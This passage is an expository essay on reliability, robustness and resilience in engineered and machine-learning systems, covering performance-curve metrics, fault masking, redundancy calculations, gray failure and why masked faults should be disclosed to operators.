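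A resilient system can still fail under this definition, since Laprie accepts that a system "can, and usually does, fail". It stops being resilient when its failures become unacceptable, and someone has to decide which failures count as unacceptable.

Woods (2015), who studies how organisations cope with accidents and surprises, sorted the technical uses of the word into four groups. The insurer could show all four:

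- Rebound is a return to the previous level after a shock. The insurer corrects the date order, and the rate of wrongful rejections goes back to 2%.
- Robustness is the capacity to absorb a wider range of disturbances. The software accepts either date order from the start.
- Graceful extensibility is the opposite of brittleness, and means stretching when a surprise pushes the system past its limits. A flood brings in ten times the usual number of claims, many of them on scraps of paper, and staff from other departments improvise a way to process them.
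- Sustained adaptability is the capacity to keep adjusting as conditions change over the years. After a decade of reorganisations and new software, the insurer still has people who can improvise like this.

The first two uses are familiar from ordinary engineering. The third is the focus of resilience engineering, a movement that began among safety researchers who studied industrial plants, railways and hospitals. Woods (2018), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, explains that this field uses "resilience" to mean an adaptive capacity different from both rebound and robustness.

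Graceful extensibility is hard to measure. Strigini (2012), in *Fault tolerance and resilience*, points out that to know whether an organisation's flexibility was useful in a crisis, one would have to know how the crisis would have developed without it. Tests are also poor predictors of how a system will handle surprises, since a system built to do well on a standard set of disturbances won't necessarily do better on others. Most quantitative work therefore measures rebound.

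### The performance curve

The usual method is to plot performance against time, from the start of a disturbance until the system has recovered. The plot gives four quantities, which are the depth of the drop, its duration, the extent of the recovery and the area lost. The area lost combines depth and duration:

A = ∫ (P₀ − P(t)) dt

where P₀ is normal performance and P(t) is performance at time t.

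Suppose the insurer has another model that sorts 1,000 letters a day by department, with an accuracy of 95%. One morning a large hospital group starts sending its letters in a new layout, and accuracy falls to 75%. A day later, the system switches to a fallback, a set of keyword rules that the model had replaced. The rules sort 88% of letters correctly. They stay in use for ten days while staff label examples of the new letters and retrain the model, which then returns to 95%. The area lost is

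(95 − 75) × 1 + (95 − 88) × 10 = 20 + 70 = 90 percentage-point-days

Each percentage-point-day is ten letters, so the incident sent 900 extra letters to the wrong department. If the model had stayed at 75% for all eleven days, the area would have been 220 percentage-point-days, so the fallback prevented 1,300 errors. Of the 90 percentage-point-days lost, 20 came from the first day and 70 from the ten days on the fallback. If the insurer had decided that 88% was good enough for now, every further week would have added another 49.

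Very different incidents can have the same area. Ninety percentage-point-days could also come from one day at 5% accuracy, or three months at 94%. In *A composite metric for evaluating system resilience with non-idealistic performance curves*, Yeligeti, Gils and Nowak (2025) therefore combine the area with the lowest level reached, the time spent below a critical level, and whether the system fully recovered. They intend the metric for many fields and for curves of any shape. In energy systems, for example, performance can fluctuate irregularly after a shock instead of dipping once.

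In their metric, the part that depends on area is

R_area = e^(−A/T)

where full performance counts as 1 and T is the length of the evaluation period. If 95% accuracy counts as full performance, A for the letter sorter is 90/95, or about 0.95 days. Over the eleven days of the incident, R_area is 0.92, but over a 30-day month it is 0.97. The analyst chooses T, and a longer period makes the same incident look milder. Yeligeti and colleagues accordingly require the same T when comparing responses to the same event. Their metric's rankings agreed with those of energy researchers who judged a set of example curves. This is evidence that the metric captures what those researchers mean by resilience, but not that it predicts how a system will handle its next shock.

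Faddi, da Mata and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative assessment of machine learning reliability and resilience*, applied such methods to an image recognition model. They subjected the model to two generative adversarial attacks, which use machine-made inputs to mislead it, and then retrained it in several rounds. To study reliability, they took statistical models that software engineers fit to the discovery of bugs during testing and fitted them to the discovery of misclassifications. The statistical models fitted better when they included covariates, which are other measured quantities that help explain the result.

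To study resilience, they predicted the fall and recovery of performance over time. The best predictions came from a linear regression with interactions between covariates. With two covariates, a regression of this kind has the form

P = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₁₂x₁x₂

If x₁ were the strength of an attack and x₂ the amount of retraining, the last term would allow retraining to help more after a strong attack than after a weak one. A developer could use such a model to estimate how much retraining a recovery will take.

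The experiment covers one image model and two attacks, and the researchers knew the correct label for each image. Most deployed systems lack such labels. The insurer learns the right department for a letter only when someone opens it, and perhaps not even then. It may have to wait weeks before it can draw its curve from a sample of letters that staff have checked by hand.

A curve also describes a single incident. To predict performance over many incidents, Strigini recommends a coverage factor c, the probability that the system tolerates a disturbance when one occurs. If disturbances are rare and occur f times a year, the expected number of failures a year is

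(1 − c) × f

With 20 layout changes a year and a coverage of 0.9, the letter sorter would fail twice a year. The insurer could reduce these failures by improving the sorter or by persuading hospitals to change their layouts less often, but only improving the sorter would make it more resilient. Strigini warns that coverage depends on the type of disturbance, so a figure for layout changes can't be reused for network outages.

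### Four ways of relating the words

Researchers, standards bodies and legislators relate reliability, robustness and resilience in at least four ways, and each leads to a different assessment of the letter sorter.

Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" as the umbrella term and make robustness one part of it. Laprie's umbrella term is "dependability". According to Strigini, some computer scientists adopted "dependability" for what everyone else still calls reliability, after "reliability" had acquired a narrow technical meaning.

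Under Rabanser and colleagues' scheme, the incident lowers the sorter's reliability because its robustness is poor. Dividing accuracy under the new conditions by normal accuracy, as they do for other changes, gives 75/95, or 0.79, for the model and 0.93 for the keyword rules. The recovery on day twelve does not raise the sorter's reliability, because their measures leave out ease of repair.

One scheme orders the three terms by the severity of the disturbance. Reliability covers normal conditions, robustness covers changed conditions, and resilience covers severe disruption. The first two definitions come from ISO/IEC TS 5723, a 2022 international vocabulary for trustworthiness. Its definition of reliability is close to the classical one, and it defines robustness as maintaining the level of performance under a variety of circumstances.

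The AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US standards agency NIST, quotes both definitions and adapts the same vocabulary for resilience. It defines AI systems as resilient if they can withstand unexpected adverse events or changes, or if they can maintain their functions and structure and "degrade safely and gracefully when this is necessary". NIST doesn't separate the steps cleanly, because it extends robustness to uses that nobody originally anticipated. The framework also contains elements of other schemes. It discusses robustness under the heading "valid and reliable", which fits the use of reliability as an umbrella term, and elsewhere describes resilience as the ability to return to normal function.

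On the ladder, the verdict depends on how severe the new layout was. If a new layout is an ordinary event for a letter sorter, the incident shows poor reliability. If the insurer had promised that accuracy would fall by no more than five points when layouts change, it shows a lack of robustness. If the new layout counts as a severe disruption, the sorter was resilient, because it kept working at a lower level and then recovered.

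This makes the ladder easy to misuse. People tend to judge a disturbance's severity by the damage it did, and small disturbances seriously damage a fragile system. Its owner can then call each bad day a severe disruption and present the recovery as proof of resilience. To prevent this, the insurer would have to classify disturbances in advance, by features such as the share of letters affected rather than by the resulting loss of accuracy.

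The University of Kentucky's *The Semantics of Resilience* compares a steel bar with a rubber band. The bar takes great force to bend but then stays bent, while the band stretches easily and snaps back unless the force breaks it. If robustness means resisting and resilience means recovering, the sorter wasn't robust, because it lost 20 points in a day, but it was resilient, because it regained 13 of them within a day and the rest ten days later.

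Some people who separate the two quantities name them differently. The ecology paper *What do you mean, 'resilient'?* recommends measuring resistance and recovery separately but treats both as components of resilience. The names matter little as long as researchers report both quantities.

A buyer who rewards recovery alone may end up with a system that needs to recover too often. Strigini illustrates this with two computers in a room full of electromagnetic noise. Computer A has heavy shielding, so the noise hardly affects it. Computer B has no shielding and fails often, but it always recovers in time to keep the service correct. Both are equally dependable in that room, yet many people would call only B resilient. B is the better choice only if its recovery mechanisms would also help against problems that shielding can't stop, and those problems are likely enough to matter. Strigini therefore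 treats resilience as a means to dependability rather than a virtue in itself.

Whether the system counts as resilient also depends on what we include in it. The model neither resisted the change nor recovered by itself. It stayed at 75% on the new mix of letters until people retrained it, and the rules sorted the letters in the meantime. By Holling's ecological test, the disturbance was too big for the model, because a different process took over control of the sorting, but the larger system, which includes the rules and the staff, absorbed the disturbance.

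Many authors use the words interchangeably. In the "resilience testing" section of *Comparison of machine-learning methodologies for accurate diagnosis of sepsis* (2021), the researchers added random noise to the test data and measured accuracy again. Deep neural networks were almost unaffected, with an average AUC of 0.990 (a score on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing), while decision trees fell to 0.634. The test involved no recovery, so most machine learning researchers would call it a robustness test. *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Protect Deep Neural Networks from Soft Errors* (2025) similarly assesses a network's "resiliency" by injecting faults and measuring how much its accuracy changes.

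By this kind of test, the sorter has poor resilience because it lost 20 points. Defining resilience as resisting and recovering leads to the opposite conclusion about the same incident.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, to be accurate, robust and secure. It uses "resilient" in two senses but doesn't make resilience a separate requirement. One paragraph says that these systems must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" and that robustness may come from technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. In the next paragraph, "resilient" means resistant to attackers.

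A letter sorter probably isn't high-risk, but a similar fallback in a high-risk system would count towards robustness under Article 15, and towards resilience if resilience means resisting and recovering. The mixed vocabulary does little harm in the legal text, because the provider has to deal with faults whatever they are called. But a provider who reads "robustness" as machine learning researchers do might test the model on altered inputs and never plan for a backup.

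| Way of relating the words | Was the letter sorter reliable? | Was it robust? | Was it resilient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability as the umbrella | Less than before, because robustness is part of reliability | No: 0.79 for the model | No separate score |
| Ladder of disturbances | Yes, if new layouts are not an ordinary condition | No, if the claim covered new layouts | Yes, if the new layout was a severe disruption |
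| Resisting and recovering | Yes, over a year: accuracy averaged 94.8% | No: it fell 20 points | Yes: it was back at 95% after 11 days |
| Interchangeable use | Depends on the test | Depends on the test | No, if the test measures only the drop |

The definition of resilience as resisting and recovering seems the most useful of the four for the dispute about masking. It separates the drop in performance from the recovery, and a fallback hides the most between the two, when the main path has failed but the service still looks acceptable. It also doesn't require agreement about which disturbances are severe. Its weakness is that whether a system counts as recovered still depends on which measure of performance someone chose to plot.

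### What persists, and for whom

Resilience isn't good in itself. Holling observed that people can easily drive the fish in a lake to extinction but find it extremely difficult to eradicate the insects that eat their crops. Those insects are highly resilient, which is bad for farmers. Resilience is also harmful in a network of hijacked computers that moves to new servers whenever the police seize the old ones.

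In the budworm example, the pulp and paper mills, the forest and the insect each had a different degree of resilience, and increasing one could reduce another. In the 1950s and 1960s, insecticide kept budworm numbers down in eastern Canada and preserved the industry in the short term. The industry built more mills, while moderate infestation persisted over larger and more uniform areas of forest. According to Holling, this left the forest and the economy exposed to a worse outbreak than any before.

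Strigini notes that each choice of what must stay constant produces a different measure, and anyone plotting a performance curve faces the same choice. If the insurer plots letters sorted per day, the line stays at 1,000 throughout the incident and the area lost is zero. Shelby's bank would also get a flat line if it plotted applications scored on time, because its credit model kept to schedule while its scores went wrong.

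An average can also hide who is affected by a drop in performance. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 daily letters are handwritten and the keyword rules can't read any of them. The rules would still reach 88% overall if they sorted 92.6% of the other letters correctly. The insurer would see only a seven-point dip, but for people who write by hand, many of them perhaps elderly, the service would have failed completely for ten days. Anyone claiming resilience should therefore say which performance persists and for whom, just as anyone claiming robustness has to name a target and a tolerance.

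### Whether disclosure belongs in the definition

None of the measures so far depends on whether anyone knows about the incident. Suppose one version of the letter sorter alerts the operator when the fallback takes over, and the operator then arranges the retraining. Another version switches to the rules without alerting anyone, and a routine retraining with freshly labelled letters happens to be due ten days later. Both versions lose 90 percentage-point-days and get the same score on every measure above.

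Rieger, Gertman and McQueen (2009), in *Resilient Control Systems*, would call only the first version resilient. They worked at Idaho National Laboratory on the computers that control power plants, factories and other critical infrastructure. Their definition requires a control system to do two things when something disturbs it, even an unforeseen problem or a deliberate attack. The system must keep working at an acceptable level, and it must preserve "state awareness", a comprehensive and timely understanding of its security and safety. A system that performs normally but leaves its operators unaware of its condition meets only the first requirement.

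Their example of a surge tank helps explain why. The tank sits between two chemical processes. When the inflow varies, its level rises or falls and the outflow stays constant. If the tank runs empty or overflows, the outflow begins to vary widely. Until then the outflow looks constant, so an operator has to see the level to know how close the tank is to either limit.

Rieger and colleagues concede that awareness matters less while a system stays well within its limits, because it merely confirms that everything is normal. But if conditions change in a way that moves those limits, nobody can assume that the system will recover, and people need to know its state to act before it reaches them.

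The letter sorter's limit changed when the fallback rules took over, because the insurer had no further substitute. Accuracy held at 88% for ten days. An operator who knew the rules had no backup would postpone any maintenance on them, while one who didn't know might take them offline on day five, believing they were not in use. The two versions have the same accuracy curve only because nothing else went wrong during those ten days.

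Two other accounts of resilience also suggest that it should reveal degradation. Strigini describes a model by Woods and Wreathall that compares an organisation under pressure to a material under strain. The organisation stretches smoothly up to a point, beyond which it has to reorganise. Woods and Wreathall emphasise "calibration", an organisation's ability to recognise which of these two conditions it is in. Laprie's longer definition requires service that people can *justifiably* trust, and it is hard to see how trust could be justified without evidence of how the system is doing. However, Laprie includes assessability, the ability to verify and evaluate a system, among the technologies for achieving resilience, not in the definition itself.

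A good argument supports that arrangement. If a system must keep its operators informed in order to count as resilient, then "informed operators make systems more resilient" is true by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. But whether alerts speed up recovery, and by how much, is an empirical question. Too many alerts could even slow it down. To find out, researchers need a measure of recovery that doesn't include the alerts.

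It is also unclear how much awareness the definition requires. *Minimum state awareness for resilient control systems* describes state awareness as accurate knowledge of a system's internal states. It treats the minimum needed to keep a system stable during a cyberattack as an open question. The problem is worse for learned systems, because their operators often can't measure the current error rate. If state awareness meant knowing the true accuracy at all times, hardly any deployed model would be resilient.

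Including awareness in the definition also would not settle who should know about a system's condition. Rieger and colleagues assign the duty of understanding a plant's condition to its operators and to government. They want operators to receive less but more relevant data, to prevent information overload, and attackers to be more confused about the system's state. They don't mention the people who use the plant's electricity, so a control system could satisfy their definition while hiding every fault from those people.

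Leaving disclosure out of the definition also has a drawback, because a supplier can then truthfully advertise a system as resilient when its operators have no idea how often it falls back. That supplier would comply with any contract or law that demands only resilience. Under Article 15, for instance, providers must declare a system's accuracy in its instructions for use, so customers know the normal level but not when the system has dropped below it. Other parts of the Act cover logging, human oversight and serious incidents. NIST likewise treats resilience and being "accountable and transparent" as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI.

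On balance, it seems better to define resilience by performance and make disclosure a separate requirement with a named recipient. *A mathematical framework for the analysis of cyber-resilient control systems* (2013) moves in this direction, even within the control systems field, by proposing separate definitions of state awareness, operational normalcy and resiliency. Rieger and colleagues' main concern still applies under this approach, because their surge tank example shows that operators need to know about shrinking reserves, whatever that need is called.

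The insurer could write two requirements for its letter sorter. Accuracy must return to within two points of normal within 14 days, and the operator must hear about any switch to the fallback within an hour. Both versions meet the first requirement, but only the version that raised an alert meets the second. After a few years of incidents, the insurer could also compare recovery times between systems that meet the second requirement and systems that don't.

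## How masking a fault affects later failures

Once the keyword rules had taken over, the insurer's letter sorter had no backup left. Masking usually keeps a service running by using up some of the system's ability to survive another fault, and users see only that the service still works. The harm depends mainly on whether anyone repairs the first fault before a second one occurs.

### Failure transparency

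In distributed computing, where many machines cooperate to provide one service, engineers often aim to hide faults. They use the term "failure transparency" for the degree to which errors and recoveries are invisible to users and to the programs that rely on the system. If a server crashes and its users move to another server without noticing, failure transparency is high. The term can mislead because "transparent" here means that people don't see the failure, while a transparent organisation is one that discloses its problems.

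*Principles of Computer System Design* (Saltzer and Kaashoek, 2009), an MIT textbook, gives two reasons for handling an error close to its source. The part of the system nearest the fault often has the best information for correcting it. DVD players, for example, use codes designed to correct errors from scratches and dust, which take much less effort than any repair a film-playing program could attempt later. An uncorrected error can also spread into good data, which makes it harder or impossible to fix. Hiding faults also saves programmers work, since they don't have to plan for every way a remote machine can break.

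But Saltzer and Kaashoek add that whenever a lower layer masks a fault, it should also report the fault to the layer above, so that someone can track how much fault tolerance remains.

### Four ways to absorb a fault

The simplest technique is to retry. If the insurer's software requests a customer's record from a database and the connection drops, it can send the request again. Retrying works well for transient faults, which pass on their own. It also hides intermittent faults, which are permanent defects that cause failures only occasionally, such as a cable that is working loose. If each attempt fails independently with probability q, three attempts all fail with probability q³. When the cable fails 1% of the time, users lose one request in a million. At 10% they lose one in a thousand, and at 50% one in eight. The cable can therefore get much worse before users complain. Until then, the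 only signs are slightly slower responses and whatever the software writes in its log.

Restarting a machine is a kind of retry, and it can mask a fault other than the one that caused the restart. Saltzer and Kaashoek describe a computer that crashes about every two weeks because of bad hardware and about every six weeks because of a software bug. The bug always crashes the machine exactly two and a half weeks after a restart, but the hardware usually fails and forces another restart before then. When the owner installs perfect hardware, the machine therefore crashes every two and a half weeks, instead of every six as the owner expected.

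Voting uses several units that do the same work. With three units, a component called a voter passes on any answer that at least two of them give. If each unit works with probability R and they fail independently, the probability that at least two work is

3R² − 2R³

For R = 0.999 this is 0.999997, so voting cuts the chance of failure from one in a thousand to three in a million. Voting can mask a wrong answer as well as a missing one. It also leaves an unusually good record of the fault, because the disagreement shows which unit was in the minority.

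Failover moves work from a broken unit to a working one, so a system can survive the complete loss of a unit if it detects the loss. Li (2016), in *Reliability Calculation of a Parallel Redundant System with Different Failure Rate*, gives the example of two cooling fans. If one fan fails and the system can detect and isolate the failure, which Li calls a covered failure, the other fan takes over. If the failure is uncovered, cooling stops even though a good fan is available. After a successful failover, the temperature stays normal, and only the record of the switch and the loss of a spare show that a fan failed.

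In automatic compensation, a controller continuously measures the gap between the actual and desired state and adjusts something to close it. If someone leaves a window open in a heated house, the thermostat runs the boiler for longer and the room stays at 20 degrees. A person who checks only the thermometer finds nothing unusual, but the fault shows up in the gas bill. Once the boiler is running all the time, any further loss of heat makes the room colder. Compensation is the hardest of the four techniques to monitor because there may be no single event to log, only a slow increase in the amount of compensation.

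### The cost of a hidden first failure

Suppose a system has two units, either of which can provide the service alone. Each fails at a constant rate λ per hour, so a single unit lasts 1/λ hours on average. E₂ is the expected time until both have failed, starting with two working units, and E₁ is the expected time starting with one.

With two units running, failures arrive at a rate of 2λ, so the first comes after 1/(2λ) hours on average. If nobody learns about it, the other unit continues alone for another 1/λ hours:

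E₂ = 1/(2λ) + 1/λ = 3/(2λ)

Now suppose that the system discloses the first failure and a repairer fixes the unit at rate μ, which means that repairs take 1/μ hours on average. With one unit working, the next event is either a second failure or a completed repair. It comes after 1/(λ + μ) hours on average, and it is a repair with probability μ/(λ + μ). A repair returns the system to two working units, so

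E₁ = 1/(λ + μ) + [μ/(λ + μ)] · E₂

E₂ = 1/(2λ) + E₁

Substituting the second equation into the first gives E₁ = (2λ + μ)/(2λ²), and therefore

E₂ = (3λ + μ)/(2λ²)

Li obtains the same two results. With a failure rate of λ = 0.001 per hour and a repair rate of μ = 0.1 per hour, one unit lasts 1,000 hours on average, two units with a hidden first failure last 1,500, and two units with disclosure and repair last 51,500. Without repair, the second unit adds only 500 hours. Nearly all of its value comes from keeping the system running while someone repairs the first. The repair finishes before a second failure about 99% of the time, so the system survives about a hundred first failures, on average, before it loses both units.

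Partial disclosure is much less valuable than it sounds. If the system discloses each first failure with probability d, and an undisclosed failure stays hidden until the other unit fails, the second equation becomes

E₂ = 1/(2λ) + d · E₁ + (1 − d)/λ

| Share of first failures disclosed | Mean time to total failure (hours) |
|---|---|
| None | 1,500 |
| 50% | 1,990 |
| 90% | 5,590 |
| 99% | 26,250 |
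| All | 51,500 |

Failing to detect one in every hundred first failures halves the system's expected life, because the pair goes through so many first failures that one eventually goes undetected.

Hiding failures does even more harm when a service needs a majority of its components to work. Saltzer and Kaashoek imagine an aircraft that needs two of its three engines to fly, where each engine lasts 6,000 hours on average. The first failure comes after an average of 2,000 hours and the second 3,000 hours later, so the aircraft lasts 5,000 hours on average, less than a single engine would. If a mechanic could replace a failed engine within an hour during the flight, the average would rise to about 6 million hours.

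### What the calculation assumes

The formulas assume that units don't wear out, repairs are perfect and somebody acts on the report. If the operator receives too many alerts and takes an average of 30 days to respond and finish the repair, the mean time to total failure drops from 51,500 hours to about 2,200.

The formulas also assume that the units fail independently. Saltzer and Kaashoek warn that disks from one manufacturer may share a defect, and that one earthquake can destroy every disk in a room. If a tenth of each unit's failures disable both units at once, the two repaired units last about 8,600 hours on average instead of 51,500. Faster repair can't raise this above 10,000 hours, because a shared failure leaves no working unit to run the service during the repair.

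Learned models that share training data are likely to violate this assumption, because they learn from the same gaps and errors. Suppose the insurer asks three classifiers to vote on each claim, and each wrongly rejects 2% of valid claims. If their errors were independent, the majority would wrongly reject only 0.12%. But all three learned from decisions by the same clerks, who rejected too many claims of one kind. If the classifiers wrongly reject exactly the same claims, the majority also rejects 2% of valid claims, no better than a single model. The voter then has no disagreement to record, so the usual trace of a fault is missing. The insurer might take the unanimous votes as evidence that the rejections are right.

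### Errors that nobody counted

A masked fault can also lead people to make bad decisions about other systems. In the early 1970s, Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto built a shared computer called MAXC with a new Intel memory chip. Saltzer and Kaashoek report the case as told by Butler Lampson, one of the designers. Nobody knew how reliable the chip was, so the designers added a code that corrected one wrong bit in a word of memory and detected two. The system never reported a memory error.

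Encouraged by this, the designers left error correction out of their next machine, the Alto, and kept only detection. The Altos ran well for several months, then began to report frequent memory errors when the centre installed a new text editor. The editor filled memory with a greater variety of bit patterns than earlier programs had, and certain patterns made the chips fail.

The designers then looked at MAXC again. Its circuits could report corrected errors, but its software logged only the uncorrectable ones. After changing the software, the designers found that MAXC's chips were failing occasionally too. The masking had protected MAXC's users from these failures, but it had also hidden information the designers needed for the Alto.

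The next model, the Alto 2, had error correction again and reported very few errors. About two years later, someone discovered that neither correction nor detection was working in a quarter of each memory card. An empty error log can mean that no errors occurred or that nothing recorded them.

Counts of masked errors are also useful because they accumulate much faster than visible failures. Saltzer and Kaashoek calculate that three arithmetic circuits, each making an error every ten seconds, would produce a wrong majority answer about once in 500 years if they voted on every operation and their errors were independent. If errors were 20 times as frequent, the voting system would fail about once a year. Someone counting disagreements between the circuits could detect that increase in a minute, while someone watching only the answers might need months or years.

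According to the textbook, fault-tolerant systems usually fail because faults "grew unnoticed until the fault tolerance of the design was exceeded". It recommends logging every fault and having someone read the logs, but notes that it is hard to motivate people to check something that seems to be working.

### An autopilot at its limit

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes a similar argument about supervising industrial plants. Automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for its effects, so supervisors don't see the trend until it is beyond control. The paper concludes that the equipment should also monitor the variables it controls for unusual movement, and that "automatic systems should fail obviously". It rejects graceful degradation as an aim for computers because a gradual decline is harder for a supervisor to detect.

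The argument depends on how well people can monitor automation. Even a motivated person can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Supervisors also lose manual skills they no longer practise, and they need time to work out what the plant is doing before they can take over safely. If the automation hands over control at the last moment, the person taking over has had little recent practice, knows little about the current state and faces an unusual problem.

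China Airlines Flight 006 had such a handover on 19 February 1985. The aircraft, a Boeing 747 with 274 people on board, was flying at 41,000 feet from Taipei to Los Angeles. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) reconstructs the sequence from the flight recorder.

At 10:11 the automatic system increased power, but the outer right engine did not respond. About 90 seconds later it stopped producing thrust. The left engines then pushed harder than the right ones, which tended to turn and roll the aircraft to the right. The autopilot compensated by turning the control wheel to the left. The autopilot could move only surfaces on the wings, whereas a pilot would have used mainly the rudder.

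The wheel stood at about 7 degrees at 10:12:30 and at about 20 degrees by 10:13:10. At 10:13:43 it reached 22.9 degrees, the most the autopilot could apply. Until then, the wings had stayed within about 4 degrees of level. The aircraft kept losing speed and began to roll to the right. When the captain switched off the autopilot at 10:14:50, the right wing was 64 degrees down. The aircraft rolled over and fell to about 9,500 feet before he regained control. It landed in San Francisco, badly damaged, with two people seriously injured.

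The NTSB concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control". But it gave the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the flight instruments, and listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. It argued that the captain would probably have been more alert to the growing force needed to keep the aircraft level if he had been flying by hand.

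Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, uses the same accident to argue that poor feedback is to blame, not automation itself. Norman imagines a captain who hands control to a first officer instead of an autopilot. The first officer would probably remark, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and the captain would start looking for the cause. An autopilot could give a similar warning when it has to compensate more than usual.

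Norman supports this with a fuel leak on another flight. The autopilot was quietly compensating for the growing imbalance when the flight engineer mentioned an odd reading on a fuel gauge. The captain then saw that the control wheel was turned to one side, and the crew found fuel streaming from the wing. Norman also describes a commuter flight that crashed in 1979 after the captain became incapacitated, and possibly died, during the landing. The captain had rarely answered the first officer's routine calls, so his silence did not alarm the first officer. No automation was involved, which suggests that a person who gives no feedback can mask a failure as well as a machine can.

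According to the NTSB, the captain of Flight 006 knew that the engine had failed, and he lost control more than three minutes after it first lost thrust. This fits poorly with Norman's account, in which the crew didn't have enough time to determine the cause. The accident supports Norman's recommendation better, because the captain didn't know how little control the autopilot had left. A message that a fault has occurred is therefore incomplete unless it includes the remaining margin. A warning at 20 degrees would have come about half a minute before the autopilot reached its limit, and 100 seconds before the captain switched it off.

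Such a warning might still have failed. The captain was concentrating on the airspeed and didn't notice the wheel turning in front of him or the instrument next to the airspeed indicator, which showed the roll for the last minute. Norman accepts that feedback is hard to present well, and gives the overuse of alarms as an example of doing it badly.

The two authors agree on more than their slogans suggest, since Bainbridge also wants the automation to report unusual corrections. They differ more over how a system should decline. An autopilot that switched itself off at the first sign of trouble would fail obviously, but it would add to the crew's work at a bad time. Bainbridge recognises this difficulty, noting that nobody can simply shut down an aircraft in flight, so it has to be stabilised. For such systems, it seems better to keep compensating and report early how much capacity is left,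 so that the failure can be obvious without being sudden.

### Gray failure

Cloud services have automatic monitors to start repairs, but a monitor can miss a fault that users notice. Huang, Guo and colleagues studied this problem in Microsoft's Azure cloud in *Gray Failure* (2017). They define gray failure as a situation in which at least one application finds a system unhealthy while the system's own monitor finds it healthy, a mismatch they call differential observability. An application here can be a program, a person or another system that uses the service.

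| | Application finds the system healthy | Application finds the system unhealthy |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitor finds it healthy** | No fault, or a minor one that the system is suppressing | Gray failure |
| **Monitor finds it unhealthy** | Repair can begin before users suffer, unless it is a false alarm | Detected failure, such as a crash |

In the lower left cell, the system masks a fault from users but discloses it to the operator. In the upper left cell, a system with a masked fault looks the same as one with no fault.

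In one Azure incident, a faulty driver cut virtual machines off from the network. The monitor relied on heartbeats, regular signals that a program is still running. These reached it through software on the same physical computer, so they never used the broken connection. The monitor kept reporting the machines as healthy until a customer complained. Hardware can fail in a similar way. *Fail-slow at Scale* (2018) collected 101 reports of components that still worked, but far more slowly than they should, including processors that ran at half speed for lack of power.

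Automatic recovery made another incident worse. A storage server was running out of capacity, but a reporting bug hid this from the program that distributed the data. The program kept sending data until the server crashed and rebooted. After each reboot the server counted as healthy again, so more data arrived and it crashed again. Eventually a monitor took it out of service, which increased the load on the remaining servers, and the same failure spread through the system. Customers' virtual machines had been reporting storage errors well before the storage service detected a problem, so an operator who had seen those reports could have acted sooner.

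Huang and colleagues also explain how extra equipment can make a service less reliable. A data centre may have n central switches that share its traffic. If a switch stops completely, the network routes around it. If it silently drops some of the data, the network usually keeps using it. A web request often needs answers from m other servers, each reached through a switch picked at random. The chance that the request passes through a particular switch is

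1 − ((n − 1)/n)^m

If a request contacts 20 servers, each through one of 4 switches chosen at random, the chance that it crosses a given switch is 99.7%. With 100 servers and 16 switches, the chance is 99.8%, so either way one bad switch can delay nearly every request. If each switch has a 1% chance of a gray failure, in which it is only partly broken, the chance that at least one is bad is 4% with 4 switches and 15% with 16. Adding switches therefore protects the service from crashes but exposes it to more gray failures.

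Gray failures often develop in stages. At first the system suppresses minor faults and appears healthy to everyone. Then users notice problems that the monitor misses. Finally the system goes down, and the monitor detects the failure too late. A program that slowly uses up memory without releasing it typically fails this way.

Better masking is one possible response. Some protocols give correct results even if nearly a third of the machines behave arbitrarily. Huang and colleagues object that these protocols are expensive and handle slow machines badly. Their more basic objection is that operators may not replace failed machines whose faults the system masks. As in the two-unit problem, failed machines can then accumulate until there are too many for the protocol to tolerate.

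Huang and colleagues prefer to narrow the gap between what monitors detect and what applications detect. Monitors can track several signs of health instead of a single heartbeat and send test traffic that resembles real use. They can also combine reports from many machines, since each has only a partial view. Huang later presented Panorama, a tool that analyses a system's code and turns its existing components into observers.

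Each remedy has a drawback. Test traffic adds load to a system that may already be struggling, and most minor faults are harmless, so reacting to all of them would produce many false alarms. Huang and colleagues warn that reports collected close to the applications may reveal a problem too late, because the layers below have already masked its early signs.

### What outputs alone cannot reveal

Gray failures are at least visible to some users. When masking is perfect, even an ideal test of the outputs fails. Let Y stand for everything a tester can observe from outside, including the content, order and timing of all the answers. Let P₀(y) be the probability of observing a particular record y when there is no fault, and P₁(y) the probability when there is a masked fault. A test is any rule that raises an alarm with probability a(y) after observing y. Its two alarm rates are

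false alarm rate = Σ a(y) · P₀(y)

detection rate = Σ a(y) · P₁(y)

If P₀(y) = P₁(y) for every y, the two sums are identical, so any test raises an alarm equally often on healthy systems and on systems with a masked fault. A test that catches 90% of masked faults, for example, also raises false alarms on 90% of healthy systems. More data or better statistics won't help, because the proof covers every rule and records of any length. The same argument applies when the tester chooses the inputs, as long as the probabilities match for every choice.

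The two-unit system gives the same answers whether one or both units are working, so the operator can't tell from correct output whether a unit has failed. The system will last 51,500 hours on average if both units are working and failures are repaired promptly, but 1,000 hours if one unit has already failed and the failure was not disclosed.

Much real masking doesn't meet this strict condition. Retries take time, and the insurer's keyword rules are wrong more often than its model. Such differences make detection possible in principle, but the tester may need many outputs, or the right answers to compare them with. If the fault changes the probability distribution of the records only slightly, the detection rate can exceed the false alarm rate only slightly. The maximum gap between the two rates is the sum of P₁(y) − P₀(y) over all the records that are more likely with the fault than without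 it.

In their textbook, Saltzer and Kaashoek give an example from computer memory. One bit in a chip is permanently stuck, and an error-correcting code corrects it every time. A technician who writes data to the memory and reads it back gets the right data, just as they would from a perfect chip. The stuck bit becomes visible only when a second bit in the same word goes wrong and the code can't correct both. Saltzer and Kaashoek therefore recommend that every fault-tolerant module have a way to report that it has masked an error.

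That report is separate from the output and could be a count of corrected errors, a status light for each unit or a log of retries. An operator can also check whether one of the two units still works by switching off the other, because the service stops if it doesn't. This test uses ordinary outputs, but it requires control over the inside of the system, which a customer or outside auditor usually lacks. The operator also has to run it when a short interruption would do little harm.

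## How recovery hides degradation in AI models and services

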